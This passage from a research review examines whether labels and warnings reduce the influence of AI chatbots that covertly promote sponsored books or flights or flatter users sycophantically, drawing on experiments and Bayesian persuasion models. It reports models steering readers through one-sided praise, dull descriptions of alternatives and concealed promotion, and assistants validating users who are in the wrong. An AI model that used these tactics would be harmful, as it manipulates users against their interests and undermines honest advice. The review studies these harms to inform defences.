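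| Concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to steer readers without their noticing | 40.7% |

A reader who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Putting the sponsored books first on the search page did not raise that rate significantly, and placing them in a chat did not work significantly better than placing them in search. The conversation itself therefore made little difference until the researchers told the model to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly within any group.

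The label and warning together lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A useful effect is still possible, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12.6 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Persuasion had added 34.4 points to the rate for chat placement. By a rough calculation, the disclosure removed about a sixth of that increase, though the true figure could be more than a third or nothing. The best estimate is well short of the halving that an intent disclosure achieved in political conversations.

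The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the disclosure group in February 2026, about two weeks after finishing with the group that saw no disclosure. Both groups answered the same kind of advertisement and passed the same screening, so a large difference between them is unlikely, but a difference of a few points in either direction would matter here.

### Who noticed the steering

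After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books the system seemed to favor. Their detection score was the share of marked books that really were sponsored, and everyone who said no scored zero.

| Group | Noticed bias | Average share of marked books that were sponsored, among those who noticed | Average detection score, everyone |
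|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average, not a count of people. In the chat persuasion group, 22.3 percent noticed bias and were right about 80 percent of the books they marked, which gives a score of roughly 17.9 percent. The low scores came mostly from people who noticed nothing. Those who noticed bias could usually name the right books, so the promotion was visible to people who looked for it. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's account, in which people need a reason to think about motives before they use what they know about persuasion.

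Some people who reported bias were probably guessing. About 11 percent of people in the two placement groups also said they had noticed bias, but in the search group the choices of those who said so were hardly better than chance. People in the concealed persuasion group reported bias at a similar rate, though those who did were right far more often.

The disclosure group's results are harder to interpret. Everyone in the group had read that the chatbot would promote some products, yet 60 percent said they had noticed no bias. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. But the question asked about "bias", and participants may reasonably think that openly labeled promotion is not bias. The score of 35.1 percent could therefore understate how many people knew which books had a sponsor.

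Noticing the promotion also did not always change people's choices. The disclosure raised the share who reported bias by 17.6 points but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points. Some readers may have recognized the promotion and still wanted the book, which is reasonable if it suits them.

### Steering by neglecting the alternatives

The researchers also analyzed how the models steered people. In the chat persuasion group, the models used superlatives or emotional language about sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than about the others. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. They gave caveats or warnings about the other books more often, by 55 points, and described them in a flat, perfunctory way more often, by 42 points.

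Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. This was the strongest predictor of their choices. Tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes was a weaker one. These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted a more one-sided reply.

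If the correlations are causal, they help explain why the labels had so little effect. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller may discount the praise for it, but has no similar reason to doubt a dull description of the unlabeled novel next to it. Checking the facts wouldn't help much either, since the models rarely made plainly false claims about sponsored books.

To conceal the promotion, the researchers told the model to keep its descriptions similar in length. This made the descriptions less one-sided. The gap in length shrank from 67 words to 29, and readers chose sponsored books less often. A company that hides its promotion may therefore make it less effective, although concealed persuasion still produced far more sponsored choices than placement did.

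### The book or a dollar

The researchers offered participants a dollar instead of the book to find out how much they valued their choices. Between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Participants in every group were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the models convinced people rather than pushing them into a choice they didn't want.

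That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so few can have been very attached to them. Because sponsorship was random, a persuaded reader also usually ended up with a book about as suitable as any other. The similar rates of keeping the book show that persuasion did not leave readers with books they valued less, but it might do more harm if the sponsor's product were worse or more expensive.

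The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points with chat placement, and a non-significant 1.2 points with search placement. In the chat persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first kept their book now took the dollar, or about one in six, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group.

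A minority apparently felt misled enough to change their decision. The share may be higher among people who had picked a promoted book, because the calculation includes people whose books had no sponsor and who had less reason to reconsider. Changing the decision is also an imperfect measure of feeling misled, since someone can resent the chatbot and still want the book.

People who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds about as often as those who had not. If the disclosure had already told them everything that mattered, the explanation afterward should have had less effect on them. Perhaps they knew that some books were sponsored but not how strongly the chatbot was promoting those books.

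### Advisors who disclose a conflict of interest

A chatbot that promotes products resembles a human advisor with a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns a commission on the fund they recommend. Experiments with human advisors suggest that disclosing such a conflict often helps the client less than one might expect and can even do harm.

The classic study is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds, and earned more for accurate estimates. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group, a note in large, bold type under the advice disclosed that the advisor gained from high estimates.

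| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average gap between advice and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average error of the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisors to inflate their advice by a further $4, but the gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50, which was not a statistically significant increase. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), people correctly expected inflated advice but badly underestimated how inflated it was. Cain suggests that advisors may have exaggerated more because they felt less guilty once the other person "has been warned", or because they expected that person to discount their advice and raised their figure to compensate.

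The average jar was worth $18.16, almost exactly the average estimate in the disclosure group, which complicates this account. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice could bring them closer to the truth, and discounting it could take them further away. Estimators did worse with disclosure partly because their estimates varied more. Cain acknowledges the problem and describes a second experiment, on local house prices, in which the 261 participants had better information. Advisors who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

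In 2019, Sunita Sah published a replication of the main study from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which also used house prices. Advisors again gave more biased advice with disclosure. Like the original, the replication found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how accurate people's estimates were or how much they discounted the advice. Pooled results from the two studies do suggest that people receiving advice earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisors is therefore better established than the effect on the people they advise.

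Other researchers have found that disclosure can help, for instance when people get feedback on the advice or can punish bad advisors. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. The advisors often knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was clearly a lie. But a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and the patient can't easily prove the advice is biased.

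Cain makes this argument to defend earlier findings, but it also applies well to the book experiment. Whether a novel deserves a lukewarm description is largely a matter of taste, so a reader can't catch the chatbot in a lie.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers and had one advise the other on which of two prize lotteries to enter. In a pretest, 98 percent of people had preferred the first lottery, but some advisors could win a prize themselves only if the other person chose the second. When these advisors kept quiet about this, 42 percent of people chose the second lottery. When they disclosed it, 76 percent did.

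When an advisor recommended the worse of two lotteries, people who knew about the advisor's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They could see the prizes in both lotteries, so a lack of information doesn't explain why people followed the advice. Refusing would have meant denying the advisor, a stranger, a prize in person. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the advisor disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

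Only some of these problems are likely to carry over to AI. Users usually decide alone and have little reason to feel guilty about costing a chatbot its commission, so social pressure should be weak. The book experiment also gave little sign that disclosure made the models exaggerate more, since they used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, although they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A company could still instruct its chatbot to promote products more aggressively once labels appeared. The most relevant risk is that people discount the advice too little because they can't tell how much a conflict of interest has distorted it.

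### How the main assistants handle advertising

Some of the largest AI services already show advertisements. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertisements to its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collected the companies' official positions as of May 2026.

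| Service | Official position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads may appear below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads appear by default for all users, drawn from advertisers' existing campaigns |
| Perplexity | Users can search for products, see product cards and buy directly |
| Meta AI | Official sources mention no paid placement within answers |
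| Claude | No ads beside conversations, no influence of advertisers on answers, and no unrequested product placements |

The same survey found no official documentation of paid advertising in several other assistants, including the Gemini app, Grok and DeepSeek. Companies that do sell advertisements usually label them and keep them visually separate from the answer.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that answers "remain independent and unbiased". The company also told users that advertisements would be "clearly labeled as sponsored", according to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails*. *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), from the marketing site SEO Day, reports that the label changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" in June. OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, and may also use past chats if the user allows personalized ads. OpenAI says the advertisements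 run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*.

If the companies keep these promises, their advertising resembles the placement groups in the book experiment more than the persuasion groups. The 61 percent figure therefore does not estimate the effect of ChatGPT's advertisements. OpenAI reports no effect on its measures of consumer trust and says that users rarely dismiss the advertisements. This suggests that the advertisements do not irritate users much, but OpenAI could see the same results if users ignored them. Users can see that an advertisement is in its own box, but they have to rely on the company's assurance that the answer above it is independent.

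A company's promise about its own app may not cover other businesses that use its model. Anthropic keeps advertising out of its Claude app, but Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the five models that promoted books in the experiment. A shop or travel site could also give the model behind its assistant a sales target.

*Just Ask for a Table* describes earlier tests with a more obvious cost to the user. With only a gentle nudge in their instructions, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also tested requests users could make to avoid these recommendations. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

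The method is to ask the assistant for a table. This could help even a user who has noticed no promotion, perhaps because the assistant then has to set the products out side by side. But the tests measured what the models recommended, not what people bought. A user who trusts the first recommendation also has no particular reason to ask for one.

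## Warnings about an assistant that agrees too much

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users and validate them whether or not they are right. For example, a chatbot may tell someone who shouted at a flatmate that the reaction was understandable, when a friend would have suggested an apology. In a large experiment, warning people about sycophancy slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right.

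### Influence without a persuader

The persuasion knowledge model assumes an agent who wants something from the target, such as a purchase or support for a campaign. Sycophancy doesn't fit this well, because the position comes from the user. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models became more sycophantic the more certain users sounded. "I am convinced" produced more agreement than "I believe", and plain statements produced less than either. An AI model could therefore agree with two people on opposite sides of the same quarrel.

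Developers train models partly on users' immediate satisfaction, and users tend to rate agreement highly, so training can make a model more agreeable, often without anyone intending it. Knowing that the company wants to keep users as customers doesn't help a suspicious user tell flattery from good advice, because both serve that aim.

The message is also welcome. The student in the electronics shop had a reason to resist the salesperson, who wanted him to spend more than he had planned, but someone who wants reassurance and gets it has no such reason. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) report in *LLM Sycophancy* that some people living with trauma, mental health problems or isolation seek out sycophantic replies as emotional support.

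People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). But novices solving technical problems in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) mostly didn't notice it. One blamed a poor performance with the more sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

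### What agreement does to people in a dispute

The main evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

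In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. Those who read the endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.6 in the other. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.3 and 1.0 points. About half of them apologized or admitted fault when writing to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who read the criticism.

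In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to improve the situation, or change something about themselves. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right (0.81 to 1.26) than those who talked to the critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to take those steps (0.22 to 0.75).

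These differences do not show how sycophancy compares with balanced advice. According to the 2025 preprint of the article, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement.

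Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers varied whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement affected their judgment of the dispute about as much as the supposed human's did.

Other studies suggest that people dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy topics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. Which version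 people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a sizable effect.

Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that advice from an ordinary AI generally brought people with different initial leanings closer together. A more sycophantic AI weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy. A warning that led people to ignore such an assistant altogether could leave them worse off.

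### Three banners of rising severity

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings would help. As in the earlier experiment, each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. This time everyone got the sycophantic version, a GPT-4o model instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

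One group saw no banner. For the other three, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

- The basic banner was an AI label, which told people that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy banner said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact banner added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

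The table shows each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the two outcomes about the dispute itself.

| Outcome | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
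| Willingness to use it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The impact banner also lowered ratings of the replies' quality (−0.14). None of the banners had a significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

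Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them. Or a warning may give them a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

### How strong the null result is

The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. Two of the six results, the effects of the basic banner and the impact banner on willingness to repair the conflict, clearly rule out an improvement that large. The basic banner's effect on feeling in the right falls on the limit after rounding. The other three results, including the effects of both explicit warnings on feeling in the right, are inconclusive. The claim that warnings do not reduce sycophancy's influence is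 therefore too strong.

The contrast between perception and influence is also less clear than the article's title suggests. The explicit banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The contrast is clearer for willingness to repair the conflict, where the estimated effects are close to zero.

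The explicit banners probably removed less than half of sycophancy's effect on how much people felt in the right. This is a rough comparison with the earlier live experiment, because everyone in this one talked to a sycophantic chatbot. In the earlier experiment, the gap between the sycophantic and critical chatbots was about 0.63 standard deviations. The explicit banners' estimated effect is about a seventh of that gap, and the largest effect consistent with the data is about a third.

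The comparison with balanced advice is less certain. If a balanced chatbot would have left people halfway between the two, the effect of sycophancy alone would be about 0.32 standard deviations, and the data would still be consistent with a warning removing half of it.

### Warnings in political discussions, and training

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' political attitudes more extreme and more certain (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warning labels in political discussions in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes. A formal model of sycophancy, described in PPC Land's *Always sycophantic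 chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, also gives little reason to expect warnings to work.

Training may change how people use a chatbot without improving their decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with GPT-4o's help. All watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Some then learned ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question or asking for criticism. Afterward, the AI was less likely to repeat their mistakes at the same place in the ranking. But it still repeated many of the mistakes somewhere in the ranking, and their final rankings did not improve significantly more than those of people who had learned general prompting skills. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence against such training.

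### Flattery that people see through

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's (2010) experiments with a clothing store's flattering leaflet suggest why recognizing flattery may not be enough to resist it. In one experiment, some people had only five seconds to answer each question about the store. According to HKUST, they rated the store's sincerity much more favorably than people who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta conclude that people correct their considered opinion of a flatterer but keep their favorable first reaction.

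Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as a parallel, but it fits only loosely. Their participants had time to think about whether they had been in the right, so according to Chan and Sengupta they should have been able to correct that judgment. They may have corrected their opinion of the chatbot without revisiting what it had led them to believe about themselves. The flattery in the leaflets worked better after a delay, so a warning's effect might also fade, but Ibrahim and colleagues measured everything right after the conversation.

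Writing about one of their own good qualities made people less open to the leaflet's flattery. Doing the same before discussing a quarrel might reduce their need for reassurance, but it could also make them surer that they had behaved well.

### Why warnings work better in some settings

Warnings roughly halved attitude change in political conversations, but had no significant effect on book choices and no reliable effect on people's judgments of their own disputes. The table converts one result from each setting to a common scale. The shares and the standardized effect on book choices are rough calculations.

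| | Political conversation | Choosing a book | Personal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Salvi and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Warning | The chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | The chatbot will promote some books, which carry labels | The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong |
| Outcome | Attitude, before and after | Book chosen | Feeling in the right, afterward only |
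| Reduction, in standard deviations | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.26) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Share of the influence removed | About half | About a sixth | About a seventh, compared with a critical chatbot |

Part of the contrast comes from describing one result as significant and the others as not. Measured in standard deviations, the warnings' effects in politics and shopping are not clearly different. But small samples do not explain the whole contrast, because the shopping results rule out a halving of the chatbot's influence. The shopping chatbot's influence was much larger to begin with, so a warning of similar strength removed a smaller share of it.

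Knowing the direction of the influence is not enough for users to resist it. The shopping labels marked every promoted book, so readers knew which books the chatbot was steering them toward. In politics, Orchinik and Rand found no significant benefit from adding the direction to a general warning. The sycophancy banner also indicated the direction, since a chatbot that agrees too much pushes users toward their own side, but users could not learn from it whether they were wrong in their particular dispute.

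Marvel and Ju's labels failed both when users were judging their own conduct and when they were discussing politics, the subject on which other warnings worked. The unpleasantness of admitting fault might explain the first failure but not the second, which suggests that the direction of the argument matters more than the topic. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against people's existing views, so the warning gave them another reason to keep an opinion they already had. To heed a warning about sycophancy, people have to doubt a conclusion they like.

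This seems the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people's initial support for a policy changed their response to the intent disclosure. If people resist only unwelcome messages, the disclosure should have had less effect on those who already agreed with the chatbot. They found no significant evidence of this, although agreeing with a motorway plan is a weaker motive than wanting to be right in a quarrel. The explanation also explains little of the shopping result, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and most readers had no particular reason to want or avoid them.

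How researchers measured the outcomes probably matters too. A participant who doesn't want to look gullible can easily report a smaller change of opinion about a policy. In the dispute experiment, participants could easily look alert by rating the chatbot lower, whereas rating themselves as less right meant admitting fault. A choice of book is less open to this problem, since participants expected to receive the book. Measuring attitudes beforehand also makes an experiment more precise. With about 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a narrower interval than Ibrahim and colleagues did with roughly 650.

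The warnings also differed in wording, and these experiments can't separate the effect of wording from the effects of the other differences. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to take the user's side every time, but their banner told participants only that it "may" agree when the user is wrong. That is closer to a general warning than to an intent disclosure. A participant could believe it and still conclude that the chatbot agreed this time because they were right.

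In a fairer test, researchers would tell some participants that the chatbot has instructions to side with them whatever they say. They would include a balanced chatbot, to show how much influence the warning could remove, and measure people's views of the dispute before and after the conversation. Some participants could pick a side in a stranger's dispute and then discuss it with the chatbot, which would separate the wish to have one's opinion confirmed from the wish to think well of oneself.

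## Whether knowing about an influence lets a user discount it

In the experiments described so far, many people who knew about an influence were still partly swayed by it. They may have failed to use what they knew, or they may have used it well and been swayed anyway. Psychologists have mostly studied the failures, while economists and cognitive scientists have used mathematical models to work out how much influence would remain if people reasoned perfectly.

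### What it takes to correct a judgment

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) used the term mental contamination for cases where an influence that people are unaware of or can't control affects their judgment in an unwanted way. They thought people could undo this effect, a process called mental correction, only if they were aware of the influence, wanted to correct for it, knew its direction and size, and had enough control over their responses to make the adjustment.

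Suppose someone asks an assistant about a job offer and gets an enthusiastic answer. Later she learns that the assistant tends to be enthusiastic about whatever users seem to want. She now knows about the influence and its direction, and she wants to choose well. But she doesn't know what a balanced answer would have been, so she can't tell how much to discount her own enthusiasm. She may also still want the job as much as before.

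Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a bias, and described "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010). Awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little. We would expect these mixed results if a warning meets only some of the four conditions and people differ in whether they meet the rest. For instance, an intent disclosure reveals the direction of an influence but not its size.

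People can also adjust too much. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty proposed that people correct according to their own theory of how something has biased them, whether or not the theory is right. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested this with 120 students at Ohio State University. The students first read an interview in which a speaker either praised their university or called its students less mature than those at a rival one. They then read a speech by the same speaker in favor of compulsory exams for final-year students. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, half of them read an instruction not to let their view of the speaker affect their answers.

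Without the instruction, students liked the exams better when the likable speaker argued for them (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardized scale). With the instruction, they liked the exams slightly less when the likable speaker argued for them (−0.07 against 0.23). Most of the change came from students who had read the unpleasant interview, who apparently decided that they had been unfair to the speaker and made up for it. The instruction did not make students more sensitive to the strength of the arguments, so they seem to have adjusted their answers without reading the speech any more critically.

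In a second experiment, some students had reason to think hard about the speech, and the speaker's likability had no effect on their opinions. When Petty and colleagues told such students to correct for likability, they corrected for a bias they didn't have, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the likable one. A user who has heard that chatbots flatter people could similarly discount praise that was deserved.

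The wish to correct may be the condition most likely to fail, because people tend to think that persuasion works on others rather than on them. Sagarin and colleagues (2002) called this the illusion of invulnerability. They taught students to tell genuine experts in advertisements from people posing as authorities. The training worked best when the researchers first showed students that they had just found a deceptive advertisement convincing. Simply telling students they were vulnerable, which is all a banner above a chat window can do, did not have the same effect.

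### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) analyzed the case in which all four conditions hold, in a theory they called Bayesian persuasion. A Bayesian is an idealized reasoner who updates beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. In the theory's best-known example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a Bayesian judge to convict.

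The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose what kind of investigation to run, but the judge knows his choice and he must report the result honestly.

His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then hears "guilty" about 60 defendants. She knows that only half of them are guilty, but a 50% chance of guilt is enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

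| Of 100 defendants | No investigation | The prosecutor's investigation | A perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty and convicted | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent and convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Guilty and acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent and acquitted | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge is right 70 percent of the time with or without the prosecutor. Listening to him can't make her do worse on average, because she could always ignore him and acquit everyone. She understands what he is doing at every point, which protects her from a loss, but he still changes 60 verdicts out of 100.

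That protection still matters a lot. If a naive judge took every report of guilt as proof, the prosecutor could run an investigation that always produced such a report. The judge would then convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 of them were guilty.

The judge's standard of proof also matters. The 50 percent threshold fits a judge who considers convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one equally bad. If she required 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor could get only about 33 convictions, of which about 3 would be wrongful, and he would need a much more informative investigation to get even those. A user can therefore limit a persuader's influence by demanding more evidence before acting, whereas knowing the persuader's strategy does not limit it.

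The judge gains nothing on average, but in more complicated cases the listener can gain a little. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. The user wants to answer correctly and knows the AI's strategy. With one question and a 30 percent chance that the answer is "yes", the result is the same as in the prosecutor example. The user also gains nothing when there are several questions with unrelated answers.

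If the answers are related, a message meant to make one "yes" believable can also reveal something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user's expected number of right answers can then rise to at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. The largest gain in their examples, with six questions, is a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. A user may gain much less. Both figures assume that the user knows the AI's strategy exactly, which users of commercial chatbots don't.

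### A model of a chatbot that agrees

Kartik Chandra and three colleagues applied similar reasoning to sycophancy in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026). Their chatbot only tends to back whatever the user has just said, whereas the prosecutor seeks a particular verdict. The chatbot needs no other information about the user.

The user is unsure about one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, and the user starts at 50 percent. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

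1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 percent of the time and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just stated.
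4. The user updates their belief.

The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. According to PPC Land, Chandra and colleagues use 50 to 70 percent as a rough guide to real systems, a range that other researchers measured in leading AI models in 2025.

The paper compares two kinds of sycophantic chatbot and two kinds of user. One chatbot may invent evidence when neither real piece supports the user's view, while the other may report only real evidence but chooses which piece. A naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often this one is sycophantic, and estimates that rate from its replies while also learning about vaccines.

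### One round with a selective but truthful chatbot

A single round of conversation shows how far knowing about a chatbot's sycophancy can help a user discount it. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and a chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies reports a child's severe reaction to a flu shot. Under Bayes' rule, the user should multiply the odds that a view is true by how many times more likely the report would be if the view were true than if it were false.

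The naive user thinks the chatbot picked the report at random. Evidence of this kind turns up 60 percent of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40 percent of the time if they are safe. The user therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises their estimated probability of danger from 50 to 60 percent.

A user who knows the chatbot's strategy expects it to report something alarming whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence is alarming. The chance of this is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if vaccines are dangerous and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if they are safe. This user therefore multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, which raises their estimate from 50 to 57 percent.

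Even after a complete correction, the user has moved toward a false belief. The remaining movement is justified, because an alarming report is somewhat more likely if vaccines are dangerous. If the chatbot invented evidence whenever it needed to, its reports would be equally likely whether or not vaccines were dangerous, and a user who knew this would not move at all. Knowing about the influence therefore lets a user discount all of it when the chatbot says whatever suits the user, but only part of it when the chatbot selects true facts.

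A reassuring report is much more informative to a user who knows about the chatbot's slant. The chatbot gives one only if neither piece of evidence was alarming, so the knowledgeable user divides the odds of danger by 2.25, while the naive user divides them by only 1.5. Part of the benefit of knowing about a chatbot's slant is being able to give more weight to reports that go against it.

The right discount depends on how much evidence the chatbot could choose from. The table extends the calculation to larger collections, for a user who knows that the chatbot always looks for supporting evidence.

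| Pieces of evidence available | A supporting report multiplies the odds by | Belief after one such report, from 50% | A contrary report divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 57% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 52% | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 50% | 58 |

A chatbot that has read much of the internet can find something to support almost any view, so if it was looking for support, the fact it gives should count for almost nothing. If it chose the fact impartially, the right factor is still 1.5. The user sees the same sentence in both cases and can't tell them apart by checking whether it is true. A warning that a chatbot "may" agree too much therefore doesn't meet Wilson and Brekke's condition that the user know the size of the influence.

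### What happened over whole conversations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous.

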